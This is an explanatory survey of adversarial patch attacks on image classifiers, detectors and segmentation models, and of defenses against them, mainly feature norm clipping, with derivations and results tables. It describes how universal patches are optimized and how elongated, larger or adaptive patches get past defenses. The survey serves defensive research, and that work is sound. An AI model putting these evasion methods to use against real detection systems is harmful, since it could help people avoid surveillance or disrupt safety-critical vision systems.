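# Suppressing Adversarial Patch Activations Inside Neural Networks

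## Adversarial patches and how networks combine local evidence

An adversarial patch is a pattern in one region of an image that an attacker has optimized to make a vision model err. The attacker can choose any pixels within that region but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The patch can be a sticker, a printed sheet or a block of pixels pasted into a digital file. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). They photographed a table with a banana on it, and the image classifier VGG16 labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took the picture again, VGG16 labeled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

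Researchers have since built patches against object detectors, which draw boxes around the people or cars in a picture, and against newer kinds of models. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch wrapped onto a sphere and optimized so that a robot with the sphere in its camera view fails its task. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a patch against models that describe infrared images in words. The same patch works against classification, captioning and question answering without further optimization.

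### The patch formula

Let x be a clean image and p the patch. In 2021 Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, wrote the attacked image x' in a form that fits nearly all of this literature:

x' = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ A(p, t)

M is a mask the same size as the image, with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. A(p, t) applies a geometric transformation t (a shift, a rotation, a change of size) to the patch p so that it lands on the region that M marks. The first term keeps the original pixels outside the patch, and the second fills the inside. In this formula, the only limit on p is that its pixels must be valid colors.

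A universal patch is one optimized to work on many images and at many positions. The attacker picks a target class ŷ and looks for the patch that solves

max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | x') ]

where E is the average over a collection of images and a range of positions and transformations. Because the background changes from one sample to the next, the patch cannot depend on anything in a particular scene. Brown and colleagues optimized a single patch in this way against five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also optimized one against four of the classifiers and tried it on the fifth. As a control they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which did far worse than the patches, so the effect does not come from simply showing the model a picture of the target.

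Anyone can print and use a universal patch without knowing the scene beforehand, but the patch must cover more area than an attack tailored to one image. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an earlier attack that fooled a classifier on most images by altering a single pixel of a 32 × 32 image, but that attack could tailor the pixel to each image and accept any wrong answer. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) reports the same trade-off for current models that take images and text together. The sensitive regions lie in different places in different images, so a shared attack needs more patches than one made for a single image.

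For detectors, only the objective changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes universal patches optimized to lower a detector's average confidence over many images. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighboring pixels keeps the pattern smooth. Hiding attacks make the detector miss an object, while appearing attacks make it report an object that isn't there.

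Most earlier research on adversarial examples studied faint noise spread over the whole image. In that setting, the attacker may change every pixel, but only by a tiny amount ε, such as 4/255 of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains why physical attacks mostly take this form. Printing and photographing a pattern loses detail, and a perturbation held within a small ε tends to lose its effect in the process. Training a model to resist faint noise does not prepare it for a strong local change. But a patch leaves most of the image clean, which can help the defender, depending on how the network weighs the clean parts against the patch.

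### From local features to one decision

A convolutional network applies small filters at every position of an image. At each position, the filters produce a vector, a list of numbers that each measure roughly how strongly some visual pattern is present nearby. The grid of these vectors is called a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to that map, usually on a coarser grid. GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014, ends with a 7 × 7 map of 49 vectors. Each vector depends mainly on a limited part of the image, called its effective receptive field. The length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is called the feature norm.

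To get from 49 vectors to one label, many networks use global average pooling: they average the vectors of all positions into one. A final layer then multiplies this average by a weight vector w_c for each class c, and the class with the highest score wins. Both steps are linear, so their order does not matter. Leaving aside a small constant, the score of class c is

S_c = w_c · (1/49) Σ f_ij = (1/49) Σ (w_c · f_ij)

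with f_ij the feature vector at position (i, j). The right-hand side is an average of 49 local scores, and w_c · f_ij is the evidence for class c at one position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this identity (with the sum in place of the average) to draw heat maps of the regions behind a classifier's decision.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found that a classifier can perform quite well by averaging local evidence alone. In their BagNet, each feature vector depends on one small square of the image, and the network averages the class evidence from all squares, ignoring their arrangement. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

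The feature norm matters so much because the evidence w_c · f equals the length of w_c times the length of f times the cosine of the angle between them. Training has fixed w_c, and the cosine cannot exceed 1, but the length of f has no such limit. A patch can therefore add a large amount of evidence at one position only by producing a long feature vector there.

### A 7 × 7 example

Suppose that each of the 49 positions in a clean image gives one unit of evidence for the true class and none for any other, so the true class averages 1. A patch then replaces the true-class evidence at one position with evidence e for a wrong class. The true class still has 48 units from the other positions, so the wrong class wins only if e is more than 48, which is very conspicuous in a map where every other value is 1.

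If the patch controls a 3 × 3 block, 40 clean positions remain. The nine controlled positions together need more than 40 units, an average of more than 40/9, or about 4.4, each. In general, a patch that controls k positions needs an average of more than (49 − k)/k at each. From k = 25 upward this threshold is less than 1, so a wrong class can win with evidence no larger than at a clean position. The example favors the defender in one respect, because a real patch can also produce negative evidence for the true class and then needs less for the wrong one.

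So a patch that affects only a small part of the feature map has to produce abnormal values, while one that affects a large part can stay closer to normal. Plain averaging protects against neither. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) put patches covering 3% of the pixels on 5,000 ImageNet images, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassified 99.9% of them.

### Attention

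Vision transformers combine local evidence differently. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector, called a token. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. The model adds one token that doesn't represent any square and passes that token's final state to the classifier.

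The tokens exchange information through attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced in this form for text. From every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j, divides by √d (d is the length of the lists), and passes the results through the softmax function, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1:

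a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The attention weight a_ij is the share that token j contributes to the update of token i. The attention output for i is the sum of all values, each multiplied by its weight, so it is an average, as in global average pooling. Pooling gives every position the same fixed weight, 1/49 in the example, but attention weights depend on the content of the tokens, and a single token can receive nearly all the weight. Attention also connects every token with every other in a single layer, while a convolution mixes only neighboring positions.

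### Where a defense can intervene

Some defenses clean the image before it reaches the network, by finding a suspicious region and erasing or smoothing it. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish such preprocessing from defenses that filter outlying features inside the network. These internal defenses leave the image unchanged and modify the feature map or the tokens, for instance by clipping, which shortens any vector that exceeds a length limit to that limit.

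A defense can also leave the features as they are and change the rule that combines them. Suppose the 7 × 7 example used the median of the 49 values instead of their average. One position with an evidence of 1,000 for the wrong class would then have no effect, and the patch would have to control 25 positions to determine the result. Xiang and colleagues call this secure aggregation; a more common term is robust aggregation. It makes some clean images harder to classify. A bird that fills five of the 49 positions produces strong evidence only at those five, and the median discards that evidence just as it discards a patch's.

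Suppressing a patch's activations means changing either the features or the rule that combines them, but the distinction is not sharp. For example, setting a feature vector to zero before averaging also changes which values the average can take.

### How researchers score attacks and defenses

The basic measures for classifiers are clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images labeled correctly, and robust accuracy, the share of attacked images labeled correctly. Both matter because a defense that erased most of every image would stop patches but leave too little of the image to classify accurately.

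Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP), which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes how it is calculated. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object's box exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 pixels that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or one third, which is below that threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Varying the confidence at which a box counts as a prediction traces a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under that curve. The mean AP over object classes is called mAP. Zhang and colleagues report that the detector Faster R-CNN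 had an AP for people of 88.52% when simulated clothes had a random pattern and 0.03% when they had an optimized one.

A lower attack success rate indicates a better defense, but the definition of success varies. In the physical tests of Zhang and colleagues, an attack succeeds on an image if no person box has both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. For a targeted attack on a classifier, success usually means that the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen class. An image assigned to another wrong class then lowers robust accuracy without counting as a success, so the two figures need not add up to 100%.

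Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel. For one class, intersection over union (IoU) is TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the pixels correctly given that class, FP those wrongly given it, and FN those the model missed. Averaging IoU over classes gives the mean IoU (mIoU), the score used in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022). Zheng and colleagues instead use IoU to measure how well a defense's mask covers the patch. In their benchmark, the defense with the most accurate masks did not protect the detectors best, so mask accuracy is a poor substitute for AP under attack. For robots, the natural measure is task success, and *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports the success rate over 500 trials per setting.

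### Non-adaptive and adaptive attacks

All these scores depend on what the attacker knew. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes the patch against the undefended model and then tries it on the defended one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker may know and change.

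Only adaptive attacks measure security, because a real attacker who learns of a defense can optimize a new patch against it. The failure of a non-adaptive patch shows only that a patch made for the undefended model does not work on the defended one. For example, local gradient smoothing, a pixel-level defense from 2019, damps regions where pixel values change abruptly, on the assumption that patches are full of sharp edges. Zheng and colleagues tested it on eleven detectors with patches made for undefended detectors, and measured a mean AP for people of 71.58% with smoothing and 30.74% without. Yu and colleagues instead included the smoothing step in the attacker's optimization. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was then 1.0%, compared with 0.3% with no defense. The first test used detectors and the second a classifier, so the figures are not directly comparable, but Yu and colleagues explain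 convincingly that a patch does not need sharp edges to work.

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, but papers differ on whether "the model" includes the defense. Yu and colleagues include it, so their white-box attacks are adaptive. The patches in Zheng and colleagues' main dataset are white-box only for the bare detectors, so they are not adaptive to the defenses. A separate experiment covers adaptive attacks.

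An adaptive attack is a good test of a defense only if the attack is strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defenses, using attacks simpler than the original ones. The designers of nearly all these defenses had already run adaptive tests themselves. The defenses concerned small-norm changes rather than patches, but the same lesson applies to patches. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which defenses are proposed and then broken. Accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019). A lower bound requires a proof that covers every patch the threat model allows, and few defenses come with one.

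## Why a small patch produces large feature vectors

In the 7 × 7 example, a patch that controlled only a few positions had to produce abnormally strong evidence there. Yu and colleagues extend this reasoning to real convolutional classifiers, in which a patch affects nearby feature vectors strongly and distant ones hardly at all. They derive a lower bound on how much a successful patch changes the feature map. The bound depends on several assumptions, and some kinds of patch violate them.

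### How far a patch reaches

Each convolution mixes neighboring positions, so after many layers a feature vector depends on a large square of pixels, its theoretical receptive field. A small patch lies inside the theoretical fields of many vectors and could in principle change them all. But the pixels in a field differ greatly in influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures a pixel's influence by a partial derivative, which is how fast the output at one position changes when that pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels for which this derivative is not negligible.

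Central pixels dominate because more paths lead from them to the output. In a one-dimensional network of ten layers where every unit adds two neighboring values from the layer below, the output depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by 252 paths, and each outermost pixel by one. The middle five pixels account for 912 of the 1,024 paths, or 89%. These path counts are binomial coefficients, which approach a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve as the number of layers grows. Luo and colleagues show that larger filters and random weights lead to the same shape.

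The effective field's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field's width grows linearly. Quadrupling the number of layers therefore makes the theoretical field four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide.

The proof assumes that all layers have similar weights. For networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, it also assumes that the units switch on and off independently of the weights. Trained networks meet neither condition exactly, and training widens the effective field. In one network for segmenting street scenes, the top units had a theoretical field of 505 × 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after. Even after training, it covered only about 7% of the theoretical field's area.

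### Deriving the bound

Let d_ij be the change in the feature vector f_ij when the patch turns the clean image x into x'. The derivation starts with where the change falls. For any feature, the change equals the average gradient along the straight line from x to x', multiplied by x' − x. Yu and colleagues approximate this average gradient by the effective receptive field E_ij, centered on (i, j):

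‖d_ij‖ ∝ g_ij, where g_ij = Σ E_ij ⊙ (x' − x)

The sum runs over all pixels, but x' − x is zero outside the patch. So g_ij adds up Gaussian weights over only the patch's pixels and falls off quickly with distance from the patch. Because E_ij is an average over many images, this step assumes that the patch has nearly the same effect on every image. It also treats all channels of the feature map alike.

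Now comes pooling. Let y be the true class, ŷ the attacker's target, and w_y and w_ŷ their weight vectors. The attack succeeds if the target's pooled score is higher:

0 < Σ (w_ŷ · f_ij + w_ŷ · d_ij − w_y · f_ij − w_y · d_ij)

The first term is the evidence for the target class in the clean image. Yu and colleagues assume that it is close to zero and drop it, along with the small constants that the classifier adds to each score. They also assume that w_ŷ is no longer than w_y, since the attacker can choose the target class freely. Writing each product as two lengths times a cosine, and dividing by the length of w_y, gives a condition that any successful patch must meet:

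0 < Σ [ ‖d_ij‖ (cos(d_ij, w_ŷ) − cos(d_ij, w_y)) − ‖f_ij‖ cos(f_ij, w_y) ]

In common classifiers the weight vectors of two classes are nearly perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, the difference between the two cosines for d_ij is at most √2. It reaches this maximum when the change adds evidence for the target and removes evidence for the true class in equal measure. Yu and colleagues set the difference to √2 and the clean cosine to its own maximum, 1:

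√2 Σ ‖d_ij‖ > Σ ‖f_ij‖

This inequality constrains only the total change, and the concentration of g_ij turns it into a statement about the largest one. Let K = Σ g_ij / max g_ij. K is the number of positions that would produce the same total if each changed as much as the most affected one. With N positions in the map, the ratio R of the largest change to the mean clean feature norm must satisfy

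R = max ‖d_ij‖ / mean ‖f_ij‖ > N / (√2 K)

For a 7 × 7 map, N is 49 and the bound takes these values:

| Equivalent number of changed positions, K | R must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 |
| 9 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 1.4 |
| 49 | 0.7 |

Setting the patch's cosine difference to √2 assumes the best possible direction for the attacker. This lowers the bound, so a real patch needs a larger change than the formula requires. Setting the clean cosine to 1 raises the bound, because it assumes that every clean vector points exactly along the true class's weights and so overstates the evidence the patch must overcome. If the clean cosine were 0.5 and the patch still reached √2, the true minimum would be half the stated one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither cosine generally reaches its limit, but defend the choice by its agreement with experiment. The bound is therefore an estimate, not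 a proven minimum, although errors in the two cosines can partly cancel because only their ratio matters.

### Measurements on ResNet-50

Yu and colleagues tested the bound on ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs with a randomly placed patch covering 5% of each image. They optimized the patch with LaVAN, an attack that maximizes the target's score minus the score of the class predicted for the clean image. The formula gave a bound of 2.2 for the measured effective-field radius of 71 pixels, and R exceeded that bound on 99.2% of the images.

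On ResNet-50's 7 × 7 final map, a bound of 2.2 corresponds to a K of about 16. A patch covering a twentieth of the image therefore had the same effect as fully changing about a third of the map's positions. The effect is much less concentrated than "a few positions" suggests, which explains why the required ratio is 2.2 rather than 20 or 30.

The average R grew with depth. It was 1.05 at the end of the first of ResNet-50's four stages, then 1.80, 2.98 and, at the last map, 3.39. For this comparison, Yu and colleagues used the change at the center of the patch instead of the largest change, because the early maps are too uneven. In the first stage, the patch changed a vector by about the length of a typical clean vector, so a defense that looks for abnormal size has a much weaker signal there than in the last stage.

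The pooling argument applies directly only to the final map. To extend it to earlier maps, Yu and colleagues reason backward through a single convolution with one channel and one spatial dimension. The inverse of such a filter spreads a peak only a short distance, so a sharp peak in the output may come with a sharp peak in the input. This makes the pattern plausible, but the measurements are better evidence.

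R measures the change in a vector, not its length afterward. Suppose the clean vector has average length and changes by 2.2 times that length. The attacked vector can be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 times the average length, depending on the direction of the change. So a patch can satisfy the bound without producing an unusually long vector. However, Yu and colleagues also compared norms directly, and the largest norm on the final map was clearly higher for patched images than for clean ones.

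*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) finds the same dominance in a network built to match photographs of the same face rather than to classify ImageNet images. Its activation maps show that the patch accounts for nearly all the activation in the last feature layer. This evidence is visual and does not test the bound.

### Why a network responds so strongly to a patch

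The bound gives the size of the change a patch must cause, but not why a small block of pixels can cause it. *LanCe* (Xu, Yu and Chen, 2019) offers an explanation based on activation maximization, a technique that repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase the activation of one chosen neuron. Researchers normally constrain the image to look natural so that a person can recognize what the neuron responds to.

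Xu and colleagues generated three images with such constraints and three without. The constrained images contained recognizable objects and had a mean activation of 3.5. The unconstrained images contained nothing recognizable and had a mean activation of 110, about 31 times as high. Xu and colleagues conclude that neurons do not distinguish meaningful patterns from meaningless ones. An attacker can also use any colors and shapes in a patch, so the patch can resemble the unconstrained images and produce activations that overwhelm those from real objects.

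The two accounts complement each other, since pooling makes large vectors necessary and the network's response to unnatural patterns makes them possible. But six images are a small sample, and one neuron's activation is not a feature norm. The 3.5 figure also comes from synthetic images, so it is only a rough guide to what photographs produce.

If a natural appearance limits activation, natural-looking patches should be weaker, but the evidence is mixed. *AdvSerial* (2026) compares several clothing patterns meant to hide people from detectors. In physical tests, the detector found people wearing NatPatch, a natural-looking pattern, 73% to 89% of the time, depending on how they moved. It found people wearing the less constrained AdvSerial pattern 8% to 36% of the time. But in digital tests on the detector YOLO-v2, NatPatch was the strongest of the earlier patterns, with a success rate of 69%.

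### Elongated, large and single-image patches

The derivation does not show that every successful patch needs large changes. On a 7 × 7 map, the required ratio drops below 1 once K exceeds about 35, so even the most affected vector may change by less than the length of an average clean vector.

An attacker can raise K without using more area by stretching the patch. A patch that covers 5% of a square image and is four times as wide as it is high spans 45% of the image's width, so it lies close to more positions than a square patch of the same area. Yu and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 fitted with the clipping layer they designed from their analysis. Robust accuracy was 58.3% against square patches, 58.1% against patches twice as wide as high, and 55.4% against patches four times as wide. The drop is in the predicted direction but small. Extra area matters more. Zhang and colleagues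 found that the same kind of clipping no longer protected a person detector once the patch's width and height were both multiplied by 1.5.

A patch made for a single image avoids the constraints in another way, because it has to outweigh only the evidence for the true class in that image, which may be weak. A universal patch has nearly the same effect on every image, so that effect must be strong enough for the images with the clearest evidence for the true class. The single image may also contain something that already favors a wrong class, in which case the term that Yu and colleagues drop from the derivation is not close to zero.

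In their experiment, robust accuracy with clipping was 50.6% against patches made for one image and 58.3% against universal ones. Yu and colleagues do not explain why clipping still works so well against single-image patches. Part of the reason may be that two elements of the argument apply to both kinds of patch. A patch's influence falls off with distance, and pooling dilutes it among all the positions.

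### Segmentation models

A segmentation model classifies every pixel separately, so no global average forces a patch to outweigh the rest of the image. Rossolini (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, rebuilds the argument for this case. Take one pixel with clean feature vector f, and let v = w_ŷ − w_y be the difference between the weights of the target class and the true class. The patch changes f by d, and the pixel flips to the target class if v · (f + d) is positive. In terms of lengths and angles, this means

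‖d‖ cos(d, v) > α ‖f‖, with α = −cos(f, v)

Rossolini argues that for a universal patch, d must on average point toward the target class, so cos(d, v) is close to 1. For a pixel that the model classified correctly and confidently, α could also be close to 1. The change must then be longer than the clean vector, and much longer for the model to assign the wrong class with high confidence.

The attacked vector f + d need not be abnormally long as well, although Rossolini concludes that it must be. Suppose f points directly away from v and the patch adds d = −2f. The attacked vector is then −f, which has the same length as f, and the score margin for the wrong class equals the earlier margin for the right one. A defense that measured only the length of the attacked vector would miss the attack.

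Distance is a better reason to expect large activations. An attack on segmentation usually aims to corrupt pixels well outside the patch, and the patch's influence on them decays along the Gaussian curve. At two standard deviations from the center, the curve is at about 14% of its peak. If the effect on the features follows the curve, a patch that needs a certain change at that distance must cause one about seven times as large at its own position. At three standard deviations, the factor is 90. A patch that alters only the pixels right beside it does not need such large activations. Rossolini also argues, without giving numbers, that the patch must over-activate some features to make up for the decay.

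Measurements support this. Rossolini added up the activations above the normal range in BiSeNet, a segmentation model for street scenes. The total was near zero for clean images and rose as the patch grew from 150 × 300 to 300 × 600 pixels. Larger patches can in theory work with weaker activations, but an attacker who optimizes only for misclassification has no reason to keep them weak. When Rossolini added a penalty on excess activation to the attack, the patches did less damage.

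Rossolini limits the argument to universal attacks, because a perturbation made for one image may not point toward the target class's weights. In the inequality above, however, a smaller cos(d, v) makes the required change larger. A small α makes an attack on a single image easier, since it means the pixel was already close to the wrong class.

### Object detectors

Many detectors also predict boxes from local features, and a hiding attack has even less need for long feature vectors than an attack on segmentation. The patch usually sits on the person it is meant to hide, right next to the features the detector uses to find that person. It only has to reduce the evidence there, which does not require a longer vector. An appearing attack does need positive evidence, but only about as much as a real object would produce at the same positions.

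*AdvSerial* describes its clothing pattern as working by suppression. Its success rate on YOLO-v2 was 89.7% whether a detection had to overlap the person's true box by an IoU of 0.1 or 0.5. If the pattern mainly shifted the boxes, it should have succeeded more often at the stricter threshold. The design also places the seams between pieces of texture where the detector is less sensitive, to avoid local spikes in the features. NapGuard, a patch detector, flagged one of 525 images with this pattern, compared with 378 and 352 for two earlier patterns. NapGuard looks for fine-grained artifacts and does not measure feature norms, so this is only indirect evidence that the activations were normal. It is still a good reason to measure the norms before applying the classifier argument to hiding attacks.

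### Large activations on clean images

Even when a patch produces large activations, their size alone does not identify it, because networks also produce very large values on clean images. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied "massive activations", a handful of entries in a network's internal vectors that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in transformers, but Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50), where they grow gradually from layer to layer.

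These very large activations appear to make networks more robust to small perturbations. A ReLU unit switches on or off at a boundary in its input space. A very large activation typically moves the input far from most of these boundaries, so a slight perturbation flips fewer units. To test this, Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a small vision transformer to zero. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%, and the share of predictions unchanged under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. Setting four random activations to zero had almost no effect on either figure.

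The experiment has limited bearing on patches in convolutional networks because it used a transformer and small perturbations. Massive activations are also single entries, while Yu and colleagues describe a patch as lengthening whole vectors at its own position. But the finding is evidence against removing the largest activations indiscriminately. In transformers, massive activations occur in fixed places and hardly vary from one input to the next, so a defense can learn their normal level from clean images and react only to what exceeds it.

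## Feature norm clipping in convolutional networks

Yu and colleagues designed feature norm clipping (FNC) based on their analysis of large feature vectors. FNC compares each vector with the others in the same feature map and shortens the ones that are too long. Because the comparison uses only the current image, the defender doesn't need to collect normal activation levels from clean images beforehand.

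### The clipping layer

Take a feature map with h × w positions and let m be its mean feature norm:

m = (1/hw) Σ ‖f_ij‖

The FNC layer replaces each vector f_ij with

g_ij = (f_ij / ‖f_ij‖) · min(‖f_ij‖, αm)

The fraction is a vector of length 1 in the direction of f_ij, and the minimum sets the new length. The layer leaves vectors shorter than αm unchanged and scales longer ones down to αm without changing their direction. For example, if the mean norm is 20 and α is 1.1, the layer multiplies every entry of a vector with norm 100 by 0.22, which reduces its norm to 22. The shortened vector still adds evidence for the same class, but less of it.

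The layer treats all long vectors alike, without detecting whether an image contains a patch or where the patch is. It also affects long vectors that real objects produce in clean images, so the defense somewhat reduces accuracy on those images.

Yu and colleagues put an FNC layer after every module of the network. In ResNet-50 the modules are its 16 residual blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. The clipping follows this addition, so the patch's influence cannot bypass it through the shortcut. The clipping parameter α is the same for all layers, while m is computed separately for each map of each image. The layers have no trained weights and add about 5% to ResNet-50's computation.

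Clipping requires an adjustment to batch normalization, a standard component of these networks that subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. Those values come from training, when no vector was clipped. Because clipping shortens many vectors, the stored values no longer match the clipped features, and the mismatch would carry over from block to block. Yu and colleagues therefore run the training images through the clipped network and recompute the stored values, which takes far less time than retraining the network.

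### The 7 × 7 example with clipping

This example uses the earlier map with 49 positions, where each clean position gives one unit of evidence for the true class. We assume that every vector points exactly along the weights of the class it supports and that these weights have length 1, so a vector's length equals its evidence. One FNC layer with α = 1.1 sits just before the average. The numbers below illustrate this single layer and do not apply to ResNet-50.

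Without clipping, a patch that controls one position wins with slightly more than 48 units. With clipping, a vector of length 48 raises the mean norm to 96/49, or 1.96, and the cap to 2.16. The layer cuts the vector to 2.16, which is far too little against the 48 units from the clean positions. The attacker can still make progress with a longer vector, because the patch's own vector counts toward the mean and therefore raises the cap. But each extra unit of length raises the cap by only 1.1/49, or 0.022. The wrong class wins when

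1.1 (48 + e)/49 > 48

which requires e to be more than about 2,090. For a patch that controls k positions, as long as clipping takes effect, the condition becomes

e > [(49 − k)/k] · [49/(1.1k) − 1]

The first bracket is the threshold without clipping, and the second is the factor by which clipping raises it. That factor is 43.5 for one position, 3.9 for nine and 1.8 for 16. With 23 or more positions, a patch can win with vectors shorter than the cap, so clipping makes no difference.

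| Positions the patch controls | Evidence needed at each, no clipping | Cap at 1.1 × mean | Cap at 1.1 × median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,090 | impossible |
| 4 | 11.3 | 114 | impossible |
| 9 | 4.4 | 17.6 | impossible |
| 16 | 2.1 | 3.7 | impossible |
| 23 | 1.13 | 1.13 | impossible |
| 24 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

A larger patch raises the cap further because its vectors make up more of the mean that sets the cap. Its vectors can also reach the higher cap at more positions.

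In the measurements on ResNet-50, a patch covering 5% of the image had the same effect as fully changing about 16 of the 49 final positions. One layer of clipping would then less than double the evidence that the patch needs, which would be weak protection. Clipping in earlier layers can help more because the patch's effect has not yet spread as far. If the effect covers 5% of the positions, the same formula gives a factor of 17. This is only a rough guide, since no global average follows those earlier maps, and the patch's vectors there stand out less even before clipping.

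Repeating the clipping also matters. The first layer cuts the vector of length 48 to 2.16, which is still about twice the new mean. A second layer placed directly after it would cut the vector to 1.13. In a real network, the filters between two FNC layers can lengthen the vector again, so each layer undoes part of what the preceding block added. Yu and colleagues measured R, the ratio of the patch's largest change to the mean clean norm, throughout ResNet-50. Clipping lowered R at every depth, and the difference from the unclipped network grew toward the end of the network.

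### A cap based on the median

A small patch cannot raise a cap that depends on the median norm. In the example, the median norm stays at 1 and the cap at 1.1 as long as the patch controls fewer than 25 positions. A patch with k positions then contributes at most 1.1k units, against 49 − k from the remaining positions. It therefore needs at least 24 positions to win, however long its vectors are. If the patch can also produce evidence against the true class, this minimum falls to 20.

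The disadvantage of a median-based cap is that it can suppress small objects in clean images. Suppose a bird fills five positions with vectors of length 5, and the other 44 positions hold background vectors of length 0.5. The mean norm is 0.96, and a mean-based cap shortens the bird's vectors to 1.06, about twice the length of the background's. The median norm is 0.5, and a median-based cap shortens them to 0.55, so the bird hardly stands out from the background. A median-based layer would probably need a larger α to keep clean accuracy, but a larger α also lets a patch keep longer vectors.

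### Results on ImageNet

Yu and colleagues added FNC to three pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used LaVAN and the original attack of Brown and colleagues to optimize universal patches that covered 5% of the image and targeted the class "toaster". All the attacks were adaptive. On ResNet-50 without a defense, clean accuracy was 76.1% and robust accuracy was 0.3%. With FNC at α = 1.1, clean accuracy was 73.3%, and robust accuracy was 59.6% against the original attack and 59.5% against LaVAN.

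The table compares FNC with three other defenses. Robust accuracy is the lower of the two results for each network.

| Defense | ResNet-50 clean | ResNet-50 robust | Inception-V3 clean | Inception-V3 robust | MobileNet-V2 clean | MobileNet-V2 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.3% | 77.9% | 0.3% | 71.6% | 4.7% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 69.8% | 0.6% | 75.0% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 10.5% |
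| Digital watermarking | 42.4% | 32.3% | 35.6% | 30.2% | 38.0% | 23.1% |
| PatchGuard | 67.0% | 31.6% | 74.8% | 23.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| FNC, α = 1.0 | 72.4% | 58.3% | 71.6% | 58.7% | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| FNC, α = 1.1 | 73.3% | 59.5% | 74.3% | 59.0% | 65.5% | 48.9% |

FNC lost three to four points of clean accuracy on the two larger networks with α = 1.1, and six points on MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones. Its robust accuracy was the highest in every comparison. On ResNet-50, the patch still lowered the defended model's accuracy by about 14 points. Part of that loss might be unavoidable, since a patch also hides whatever is behind it.

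Digital watermarking finds the parts of an image that most influence the classification and erases them. In a clean image, those parts usually belong to the object, which explains the very low clean accuracy.

The comparison with PatchGuard is less informative. Xiang and colleagues designed PatchGuard for networks with small receptive fields, where a patch can reach only a few feature vectors and a mask can cover all of them. Yu and colleagues applied it to ordinary networks, where a patch's influence extends beyond the mask. PatchGuard therefore scored low because it was used on networks it wasn't designed for, although the low scores also show why a defense that works on standard networks is convenient.

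### Results on CIFAR-10

PatchGuard and FNC performed equally well on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Yu and colleagues used ResNet-110, a deeper network for small images, and set α to 1.2. They also tested Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), a form of adversarial training on images with simulated patches. DOA requires so much computation that they did not run it on ImageNet.

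| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust, original attack | Robust, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 91.7% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| Digital watermarking | 49.1% | 39.2% | 33.7% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.8% |
| PatchGuard | 92.5% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
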